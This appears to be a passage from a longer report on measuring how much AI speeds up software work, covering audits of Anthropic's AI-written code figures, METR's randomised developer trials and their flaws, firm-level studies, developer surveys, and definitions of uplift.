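An outside auditor could settle some of the remaining doubts fairly cheaply. For example, the auditor could draw 400 merged changes at random, compare each with the session logs and ask its author how it was made. If 80% were Claude's work, the margin of error would be about plus or minus four percentage points. The auditor could also check how many of Claude's lines were still in use three months later, and recalculate old figures under the current definition. These last two checks would reveal the most, because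 a single published percentage doesn't show how much code was later deleted or how the definition has changed.

Auditors have begun to get this kind of access, though to answer broader questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR nonpublic information for its first Frontier Risk Report, including how they use their models internally. An evaluator with access to all four companies could apply one definition of AI-written code to each, which would make their figures comparable.

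In the deepest investigation so far, which covered only Anthropic, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, reviewed internal data on models, staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

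METR's estimate matches Kwa's estimate of 1.8x, which started from the eightfold rise in code. The match is encouraging because METR mainly used measures of model capability, which don't depend on how much code anyone wrote. But it is partly luck, since METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when models from other companies are included.

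Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's unreleased internal models make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. One could still argue this from the public models alone. Mowshowitz also notes that including the internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7x to about 1.9x.

The investigation also shows the limits of a voluntary audit. Anthropic could redact anything nonpublic, and it removed most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is believable. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose the existence of redactions. It adds that much of the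 redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore get a valuable judgement from people with less to gain than Anthropic, but they can't check the reasoning.

### Does more code mean more software?

Even a complete and honest count of AI-written code could be a bad measure of automation if the extra code doesn't lead to more working software. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value.

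The study by Chen and Stratton is the best test of this so far. Their data cover about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026 and come from Jellyfish, which sells companies a platform for tracking their engineering teams' work. The records for each firm combine code activity, calendars, staff records, tickets describing each piece of work, and use of three AI tools (Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). A developer who switches between these tools therefore doesn't look like a new user of AI. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but not for scientific content.

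Chen and Stratton compared early adopters of AI tools with firms that had not adopted them yet. Suppose one firm gives its engineers an agent in March and another does so in September. If commits rise by 25% at the first firm between March and September and by 5% at the second, the agent's estimated effect is about 20 percentage points. The second firm's 5% is an estimate of how much commits would have risen at the first without the agent.

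The comparison is valid only if the two firms would otherwise have developed alike. It would be misleading if one firm bought an agent because it was about to start a big project. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopts an agent depends largely on how long its security checks, legal approval and trials take, which probably has little to do with how fast it is growing. This is plausible but remains an assumption.

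| Measure | Effect of AI assistants | Effect of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12%, not significant | 30% |
| Commits | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 5%, not significant | 23% |
| Tickets and whole projects completed | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

Agents clearly led to more code, but Chen and Stratton could not detect an increase in finished work. Their estimates are compatible with a rise of up to 12%, so any increase in finished work was less than half the increase in lines of code. If firms had started to write bigger tickets, that would hide a real increase. Chen and Stratton therefore used machine learning to predict how long each ticket would take an engineer, and found no change in the average.

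The extra code also did not visibly replace engineers. For agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment at the firms, but a fall of up to 13.8% in engineering jobs is still consistent with the data. At least up to March 2026, a rising code share was not a sign that firms needed fewer people overall.

The 30% rise is much smaller than Anthropic's eightfold one, partly because Chen and Stratton measure the effect of a firm adopting a tool, and many engineers at that firm may hardly use it. Their data also end before the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic measured its increase. Finally, Anthropic's figure includes the effects of everything that changed since 2024, while Chen and Stratton try to isolate what AI caused.

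A study of about 100,000 developers by researchers linked to MIT also found that the amount of code grew far more than the amount of software developers released. Releases are closer to what users care about than lines of code are, but a single release can contain anything from a one-line correction to a year's work. Releases also lag behind the code, so some of the gap might close later as unfinished projects reach users.

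Code also appears to have become a poor guide to output, judging by Anthropic's own figures. Kwa considers an extreme case in which every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, an engineer who used to spend half the week on each could only double the other work, and so would need only twice as much code. For an eightfold increase in code to be useful in this model, coding would have had to take up 87.5% of the engineer's time before AI. Otherwise, code must be replacing some of the other work, as when an automated test replaces a manual check, or much of the additional code must be wordier or less valuable than before.

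Some of the extra code may be held up in review, where Chen and Stratton found a bottleneck. Anthropic reports that human review has also become a bottleneck in its own teams as people produce more code. It now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. A test on past changes found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents before they reached users. If such tools make review much faster, the same growth in code could lead to far more finished software than it did in the firms Chen and Stratton studied. A forecaster who converted code volume into output at the early 2026 rate would then underestimate later progress.

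## Randomised trials of perceived and measured speedup

A randomised trial can estimate how long software work would have taken without AI, which even a complete count of finished software would leave out. Researchers randomly choose which tasks on a list a developer may use AI for, then compare the average times with and without it. Random assignment should make the two groups of tasks about equally hard, so a large difference in time is probably due to AI. If the researchers also ask the developers how much AI helped, they can compare the answers with the measured difference.

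The early trials mostly used artificial tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, with or without GitHub Copilot. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, list the result as 56% faster with AI. They point out that the task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code in language models' training data. Their own trial, run at METR, used real work.

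### The early-2025 trial

The participants were 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. One of them, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. The trial went as follows:

1. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split large ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible.
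2. They forecast how long each task would take them with AI and without it.
3. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.
4. The developers did the tasks in any order they liked, for $150 an hour. When the rules allowed AI, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
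5. They logged their active working time on each task, both before and after another developer reviewed the code, and usually recorded their screens.
6. At the end of the study, they estimated how much AI had changed the time their tasks took.

The developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). The researchers also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. Their predictions were even further off, with the economists expecting an average time saving of 39% and the machine learning experts 38%.

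The 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for how hard each task looked in advance:

log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

The change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. They were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. A simple comparison of average times ignores this difference and gives a slowdown of 34%.

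The trial is stronger evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed than that AI slowed them down. The interval's lower end is a slowdown of only 2%, and one of the alternative methods that Becker and colleagues tried gives a somewhat wider interval, so the true effect could be close to zero. But the developers estimated that tasks took 20% less time with AI, which is far outside the interval.

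The developers also reported their own working times, but these deserve more trust than the estimates. Developers only had to note how long they had worked on a task they had just done, whereas for the estimate at the end they had to compare that with work they hadn't done. Many errors in the logs would also cancel out. If a developer always rounds up by 10%, the ratio between the two kinds of task stays the same. The researchers also checked the logs against screen recordings. For the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to the logs and 25% according to the recordings.

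The developers still had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times both with and without AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the savings they expected fell. A developer's judgement could therefore help to sort tasks by how much AI would help, even if it was badly wrong about AI's average effect.

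### Why AI cost them time, and why they didn't notice

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warn that the trial is too small for firm conclusions about any one of them.

The first is the misperception. Developers didn't have to use AI, so if they could tell when it was slowing them down, they should have stopped using it, and the average effect should have been no worse than zero. They kept using it because they thought it was helping.

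The other four reasons concern the work and the tools. The developers already knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the types of task they knew best. The projects were large and complex. The AI models lacked unwritten information, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that older data would still work. Finally, the output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and solving it by hand.

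The researchers had people label 143 hours of the video recordings, about 29% of all the time worked, at a resolution of about ten seconds. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share writing prompts, and a somewhat larger share idle. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

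It is less clear why the developers didn't notice the slowdown. The most relevant evidence is that several found work with AI less tiring, though others felt no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. They may have judged time partly by effort. A task that takes an hour of concentration by hand might take 70 minutes with AI but feel shorter, because only 25 of those minutes require concentration and the rest go to waiting, skimming and small corrections. The developers also never did the same task both ways, so they had no direct comparison to correct that impression. Firm time limits would help people who misjudge time in this way, and another participant, Quentin Anthony, later advised setting them for interactions with language models, according to The Decoder (2025).

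### How large the gap was

The result is easier to compare with other evidence as a speed uplift:

perceived uplift = 1 / (1 − 0.20) = 1.25x

measured uplift = 1 / (1 + 0.19) ≈ 0.84x

overstatement = 1.25 / 0.84 ≈ 1.5

The developers overestimated their speed with AI, relative to working without it, by a factor of about 1.5. The confidence interval for the measured effect alone gives a range of about 1.3 to 1.7 for this factor, and having answers from only 16 people adds more uncertainty.

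The trial can't show how to correct other self-reported speedups, because it measured one average effect with one generation of tools. Its results support two corrections that give different answers. In a survey by METR (2026), for instance, the median respondent reported a speed change of 3x, and dividing by 1.5 would give 2x. The other correction uses the developers' error in working time, which was 39 percentage points (they estimated 20% less time and took 19% more). A 3x uplift is a time saving of 67%, and subtracting 39 points leaves 28%, or an uplift of about 1.4x.

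Better tools might make the error smaller. A developer who is 10% slower on a two-hour task has lost 12 minutes, which is easy to miss, but one who finishes a week's work in an afternoon will almost certainly notice. The error could also grow if people overestimate how long an agent's work would have taken them. The participants knew their own projects extremely well, but someone who builds an app in an unfamiliar language has much less idea how long it would have taken by hand, and could be wrong in either direction.

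Self-reported speedup also depends on the question asked. Developers in the trial gave one number for all their tasks, where 2 meant twice as fast and 0.5 meant half as fast. Interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after their last task, so some developers may have relied on fairly old memories. A question about the value of their work would also require them to guess which tasks they would have chosen without AI. Anyone who has heard that developers in this trial overestimated AI's help may now give a lower answer, which would make a correction based on the trial too large.

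The 1.5 is most safely used to show that an average of self-reported speedups can be wrong by enough to make a slowdown look like a speedup.

### Objections to the early trial

The study had only 16 developers, but each worked under both conditions and 246 tasks contributed to the estimate, which partly compensates for the small sample. AI slowed 75% of the developers, so a single outlier doesn't explain the result. Becker and colleagues also calculated the effect in several other ways, and all gave similar slowdowns. However, collecting more tasks from the same 16 people doesn't make them representative of programmers in general, and Becker and colleagues don't claim that they are.

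The developers' familiarity with their code limits how far the result applies, but doesn't make it wrong. Becker and colleagues name this familiarity as one of the likely causes of the slowdown, and say their findings are compatible with large speedups on new projects or in code the developer doesn't know. The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to AI's effect on the software industry, even in early 2025.

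The hardest objection to settle is that the developers had too little practice with AI tools. Most had used chatbots for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor before, and each got basic training in a 30-minute call. Becker and colleagues reply that developers with and without previous Cursor experience had similar slowdowns, and that results didn't improve noticeably over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The only developer with more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI, which critics could take as a sign that practice eventually helps. After publication, a second developer said they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and including their tasks brings the estimated speedup for the experienced group to about zero. Two developers are too few to show whether more experience helps.

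The developers might also have taken longer with AI because they did more within each task. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, although a difference that large could easily be due to chance. But developers who said AI had widened the scope of their tasks had a smaller slowdown, and it should have been larger if the extra work explained it. Hourly pay may also have given developers little reason to hurry. Becker and colleagues chose it because a bonus for each finished task could have tempted them to split up their work or lower their standards.

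Few developers broke the rules. AI appeared in 3 of 54 labelled recordings of tasks that forbade it, and the researchers removed one developer from the study for widespread cheating. Developers also did not prompt an AI model in 16% of the labelled recordings of tasks that allowed it. Using AI when it was forbidden and not using it when it was allowed both make the two groups of tasks more alike, which would tend to hide any effect of AI, good or bad.

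Unfinished tasks could have been a more serious problem. If developers had abandoned hard tasks when they couldn't use AI, the remaining tasks in that group would have been easier, making AI look slower than it was. Developers failed to complete seven tasks assigned without AI and six assigned with it, and those who completed all their tasks had a slowdown of 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24, mostly because the tasks were too hard, no longer relevant or already done by someone else. They told the researchers that the AI rules had not affected these decisions.

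### The late-2025 trial

In METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, some small or recently started. By this time, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speed uplift |
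|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | All 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025 | 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

The results suggest that AI had begun to save developers time, but both intervals for late 2025 include no change. Some posts nonetheless presented the trial as proof of an 18% productivity gain. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected that METR had not claimed this and that METR considered the data too compromised to be reliable. The 18% figure also refers to time saved by ten people, which is equivalent to working 22% faster.

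METR distrusts the data mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks. After the first trial, one participant had already said they were unlikely to take part again because they didn't want to do half of their work by hand. In the second trial, one developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, because it would be painful if those tasks were randomly assigned to the no-AI group. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

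Random assignment can only balance the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on ordinary tasks and 60% on those that suit it well, and the developer keeps all of the second kind out of the trial. As the tools improve, more tasks suit AI, but the trial doesn't detect the change:

| Tasks that suit AI well | True time saving | True speed uplift | Saving the trial finds |
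|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 22% | 1.27x | 5% |
| 5 of 10 | 33% | 1.48x | 5% |
| 7 of 10 | 44% | 1.77x | 5% |

Real developers withhold only some of these tasks, so the trial would still capture part of the growth. But the example shows that a randomised trial can mismeasure both the level and the trend of speedup, even when every task is properly randomised and timed. A trial that compares AI with no AI works best when developers don't much mind which they are assigned, and by late 2025 many had a strong preference.

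Lower pay probably made this worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers had less reason to accept working without AI. Because the tools, the projects and the pay all changed between the trials, the difference between their results can't be attributed to better AI alone. The developers who agreed to return for a third of the pay may also differ from the six who didn't.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. In the first trial, by contrast, the two groups had almost equal numbers of unfinished tasks.

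Agents also made the time logs less reliable. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on something unrelated until it finished. If the agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer spends ten minutes on instructions and checking, the task takes ten minutes of attention but 50 minutes from start to finish. Someone who logs 50 minutes makes AI look much slower than someone who logs ten. Ten minutes is closer to the active time that the first trial asked for, but it may leave out time lost switching between tasks. This error could make AI look slower or faster than it is, whereas withheld tasks most likely make it look less useful than it is.

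Some developers also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The time saved would understate AI's benefit if it led them to write more tests, and overstate it if it led to worse code.

### How much could the missing tasks matter?

METR concludes that the measured speedup is probably a lower bound on the true speedup for these developers. It also thinks AI probably sped them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this on conversations with them and treats the trial as only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

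The argument for a lower bound partly depends on the belief that AI would have helped most with the withheld tasks. Nobody timed those tasks, so the belief rests on the developers' own judgement, and the first trial discredited developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up. But the argument only requires them to know which tasks AI helps with more than others, and the first trial suggests that developers can tell.

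*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated a time saving of 6% for the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest, so tasks with larger forecast savings again had larger estimated savings. This is weak evidence, since TFD chose the one-hour threshold after finding that larger thresholds tended to produce larger differences, and didn't calculate how much of the gap could be chance. A saving of an hour is also only possible on fairly long tasks, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

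The effect also seemed to vary between developers. Using a model that allows a different effect for each developer, TFD estimated an average saving of 7%, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

TFD then made a rough allowance for the missing data by assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were absent, and that those would have resembled the most favourable cases in the sample. The calculation has three steps:

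- For missing tasks, average the overall saving of 6% with one that is seven points higher (the gap between 12% and 5%), which gives 9.5%.
- For missing developers, do the same with the top developer's 25%, which gives 28.5%.
- Average the two results.

These rounded figures give 19%, while TFD reports 20%, or an uplift of 1.25x. TFD deliberately chose values that favour large speedups and doesn't present the result as a best guess.

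Even so, it isn't an upper limit. The calculation can only fill the gaps with effects about as large as those in the data, and the developers may have withheld tasks unlike any they submitted. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time. If tasks like that would have made up a fifth of the developers' hours without AI, and AI saved 6% on everything else, the total saving would be 23%. If they made up half, it would be 48%, an uplift of 1.9x. The trial contains almost no information about which is closer to the truth, because the developers' choices of which tasks to submit concealed the share of such tasks.

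METR could reduce the problem by running shorter, more intensive trials and paying more, so that more developers agree to work without AI. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part. Such a trial would also need many more developers, because it would compare different people instead of comparing tasks done by the same person.

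### One task, two models

METR next tried giving every participant AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a November 2026 pilot, randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing AI model to a particular use.)

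Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. This speedup is relative to Opus 4.6 rather than to working without AI, so it is a different quantity from the 1.8x that Kwa derived for Anthropic's research pace.

The design avoids the worst problems of the late-2025 trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so people who depend on it have much less reason to refuse to take part. The researchers choose the task, so participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best. Everyone works towards the same measurable goal, so participants can't choose an easier version of the task or produce a different kind of output.

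However, the result leaves out the speedup from the older model, Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast on this task as working without AI, Fable 5 made them about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made them three times as fast, Fable 5 made them 5.4 times as fast. To find the total speedup, someone would still have to do the task without AI or estimate how long that would take.

A single task also can't represent a whole job. A script's running time is easy to measure, so an agent can try a change, time the result and try again with little help. Much of a researcher's work has no such measure. The pilot therefore probably tested the newer model on work that AI does unusually well, though this would have helped the older model too.

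The 1.8x also depends on the target. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut the running time by 48% in five hours and by 50% in eight, while people with Fable 5 reached those points after 4.2 and 4.4 hours. The speedup from the newer model would be 1.8x for the 50% target but only 1.2x for the 48% target. When progress slows towards the end, a small difference in performance can look like a large difference in time.

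The pilot measured active human time, which suits work with agents better than logs of whole tasks do. But a task that takes less human time may not finish sooner. A model that works unattended overnight might halve the hours a person puts in and still delay the result by a day.

Repeated trials of this kind could still measure a trend. If each new model gives a measured speedup of 1.8x over the last, the total is 3.2x after two steps and 5.8x after three. Errors also multiply, so if the true speedup at each step were 1.5x, the true total after three steps would be 3.4x. Researchers would also have to replace tasks that the latest model can finish almost at once, and the new tasks might favour AI more or less than the old ones.

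The same design can test people's perception of recent tools. Researchers could ask participants who had Fable 5 how long the same progress would have taken them with Opus 4.6, and compare their answers with the time the Opus 4.6 group needed. Participants who had used both models before would at least be familiar with both, whereas a developer who hasn't written code by hand for a year has to rely on a fading memory of working without AI.

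## Surveys of developers and researchers

Trials like these are slow and expensive, so most figures for AI's effect on software work come from asking developers. A survey can reach thousands of people at private companies whose code outsiders can't scan, but the results depend heavily on who responds and exactly what they are asked.

One of the largest recent surveys comes from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of the more than 15,000 professional developers JetBrains surveyed from May to July 2026 were using coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% were using them daily. JetBrains set quotas for each region and reweighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its own products, so that its customers wouldn't dominate the results. However, these adjustments don't correct for any bias that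 arises if developers who like AI are more willing to fill in a survey.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, got a much lower figure at about the same time. In April 2026 it asked, "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% said they did so daily, up from 14% in 2025. The respondents included students and academic researchers, but the figure was only 40% among developers. Real growth between April and the summer could explain some of the remaining 28-point gap, since JetBrains found that the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January to 39% in its summer survey. The rest probably comes from differences in who answered and in what they took "agent" to mean, since some may count Copilot's suggestions in an editor.

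A second 90% figure comes from DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software teams. In its 2025 survey, 90% of respondents used AI at work and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive (Google Cloud, 2025). DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, put the sample at nearly 5,000. DORA counted any use of AI, while JetBrains counted weekly use of agents, so the matching figures don't show that use stayed flat between 2025 and 2026.

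DORA's results are also hard to turn into amounts. Some questions in DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025) have answers that run from "Not at all" to "Extremely", which can rank respondents but can't show how many hours AI saved them. DORA also changed how it measured outcomes in 2025, and the results differed considerably from those of 2024, according to TechTarget. The change in method makes it hard to tell how much of that difference was real. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, described the new figures as relative and the gain as "not a huge improvement".

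### When the question changes

Stack Overflow's annual survey has asked about AI since 2023. The share of respondents who used AI tools rose from 44% that year to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In those years, the survey asked whether people used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 it asked whether they used AI tools or agents "in your role at work" and gave them a list of tools to tick, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). A developer who uses a chatbot only to draft emails could truthfully answer no to the old question and tick a box in the new one. The 2026 survey also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data had to define professionals differently for that year.

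The sample has changed too, falling from 49,000 respondents in 2025 (Tech Brew, 2025) to 30,903 in 2026 (Stack Overflow, *Developer Survey 2026*, 2026). Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. But many people now visit the site less because they take simple questions to AI, and 64% of respondents said they visited less for such questions (Stack Overflow, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). If the heaviest AI users stop visiting first, they are the least likely to see the invitation, and the survey will increasingly underestimate AI use as it grows.

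Results about trust changed even more. Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year". However, the 2026 survey had new answer options, most of them conditional:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
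| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, many of whom might have said a year earlier that they distrusted it. The share who trust AI for many tasks is 23%. So trust either almost tripled or fell by about a quarter, depending on which answers count as trust.

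Even the group a percentage describes can be unclear. According to the survey's website, 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. In its blog post, Stack Overflow seems to give the same figures, but as percentages of people who use AI daily. If the blog post is right, the share among all respondents is lower than 80%.

Survey results also differ on how widely particular tools are used. JetBrains found almost twice as many developers using Claude Code (39%) as GitHub Copilot (21%). In Stack Overflow's results, which seem to cover only people who use agents, the two were much closer, at 66% and 59%.

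### How much of the code

JetBrains also asked developers how they had produced their code for work in the previous month. On average, they said that 47% was "fully generated by AI agents", 38% was written by them "with some AI assistance", and 27% was written by them without any, according to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026).

The averages add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges, such as 1–20% or 81–99%, and JetBrains used the midpoint of each range. A developer whose true split was 90%, 5% and 5% would have chosen 81–99% once and 1–20% twice. The midpoints of those ranges are 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, which add up to 111%. JetBrains discarded the least realistic answers, but would have kept those of someone who chose 81–99%, 41–60% and 21–40%, even though the lowest values in those ranges add up to 143%. Scaling the averages down to a total of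 100% gives about 42%, 34% and 24%.

The same answers to this survey could support a headline that AI writes 42% of code or one that AI is involved in 76%.

The first figure matches the 42% for 2025 from Sonar, which sells software that checks code for errors, but Sonar's figure also includes code that AI had only "significantly assisted". Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) dates the survey to October 2025 and gives a sample of 1,149, of whom 979 answered this question, according to EconoTimes. Respondents expected the share to reach 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027. JetBrains' results can't show whether the 2026 forecast was right, because that depends on how much of the code with "some" assistance had significant assistance.

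Another survey, State of Web Dev AI, had 7,258 respondents. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports that respondents' average estimate of how much of their code AI generated doubled from 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. The survey's organisers warn, in a passage quoted on beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, that people who already use and care about AI are probably more likely to take part. This could make the averages too high without affecting their growth much, as long as the survey attracts the same sort of people each year.

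Hanover Research surveyed 200 US technology managers for New Relic, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. All of them worked at larger companies that already used AI for software engineering. EconoTimes reports that 67% put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code at between 51% and 75%.

| Survey | Respondents | What counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, October 2025 | 979 people who had used AI at work | Generated or significantly assisted | 42% on average |
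| State of Web Dev AI, 2026 | 7,258 web developers | Generated | 56% on average |
| New Relic, published June 2026 | 200 US managers | Generated or significantly refactored | 51–75%, according to two-thirds |
| JetBrains, mid-2026 | Over 15,000 developers | Fully generated by agents | 47% on average |
| JetBrains, mid-2026 | The same developers | Any AI involvement | 73–85% on average |

The last row is a range because one can either subtract the 27% from 100% or add the 47% and the 38%.

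Each of these averages counts every developer equally, so none of them measures AI's share of all the code. If one developer produces 1,000 lines, 90% of them with agents, and another produces 200 lines, 10% of them with agents, the average is 50%, but agents wrote 920 of the 1,200 lines, or 77%. If people who use agents heavily also produce the most code, which seems likely, a survey average understates AI's share of the total.

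Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. JetBrains found that 32% to 35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea generated more than 80% of their code with agents, about twice the share in Europe. But China had the lowest share of AI-generated code of the six countries in the classifier study by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, which covered public code from the end of 2024. Chinese developers may have adopted agents quickly since then, which would mean that the ranking had changed. The two results could also differ without such a change if Chinese developers use AI more in private work than in public projects, or answer questions about AI differently.

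The sponsors all have something to sell, which probably affects what they emphasise more than it affects respondents' answers. Sonar, for example, says in its summary that AI "accounts for 42% of committed code", without mentioning that the figure is an estimate and counts code "significantly assisted" by AI. It also says that checking AI code has become a bottleneck, and that users of its main product are 44% less likely to have outages caused by such code.

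### What "faster" means

Questions about time saved can produce even stranger trends. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to a survey by the project management software company Atlassian. AI is unlikely to have become so much less useful while the tools improved and far more developers adopted agents. Atlassian may have reached different people or asked in a different way. Developers may also have started to compare their work with last year's AI tools instead of with no AI, or to subtract the time they spend correcting AI's mistakes.

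Even a careful respondent can't give a single correct answer to "how much faster are you with AI?", because people change what they work on once they have it. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, distinguish the tasks that someone would do without AI (old tasks) from those that the same person does with AI available (new tasks). That gives three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they would take with it.
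- Uplift on new tasks is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift in value is the value of the new tasks divided by the value of the old ones, for the same working time.

Under some assumptions, they always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Take a developer who works eight hours a day without AI, seven on design and one on dashboards (pages of charts that summarise data). AI then makes dashboards ten times faster to build and doesn't help with design. Suppose the value of the day's work is

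value = design^(7/8) × dashboards^(1/8)

where one unit of each is what the developer could produce in an hour without AI. With this formula, the best plan is always to spend seven-eighths of the time on design, however fast dashboards become. The developer therefore keeps the same hours and builds ten times as many dashboards.

- The old tasks now take 7.1 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 8 / 7.1 ≈ 1.13x.
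- The value of the day's work rises by a factor of 10^(1/8) ≈ 1.33x.
- The new tasks would take 7 + 10 = 17 hours without AI, an uplift of 17 / 8 ≈ 2.13x.

The developer could honestly give any of these answers. Someone who thinks only of the tasks where AI helps could also say 10x.

The order holds because the developer chooses what to do. With AI, they could do the old mix of tasks 1.13 times over in a day, so if they choose a different mix, it must be worth at least that much. Without AI, they could do everything they do now in a 17-hour day, and could probably find a better use for some of those hours than ten dashboards, so AI is worth at most as much as a 17-hour day. Economists use the same reasoning to measure the cost of living, where people buy more of whatever has become cheaper.

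The gap widens as AI improves:

| Speedup on dashboards | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.07x | 1.09x | 1.13x |
| 10x | 1.13x | 1.33x | 2.13x |
| 100x | 1.14x | 1.78x | 13.4x |

When the speedup on dashboards goes from 10x to 100x, the value of the work rises by a third, but uplift on new tasks rises more than sixfold. If respondents think of their new tasks when they answer, an annual survey will therefore greatly exaggerate the growth in AI's value, even if everyone answers accurately. Uplift on old tasks understates the growth, because it can never exceed 8/7, or about 1.14x, when AI doesn't help with the other seven hours.

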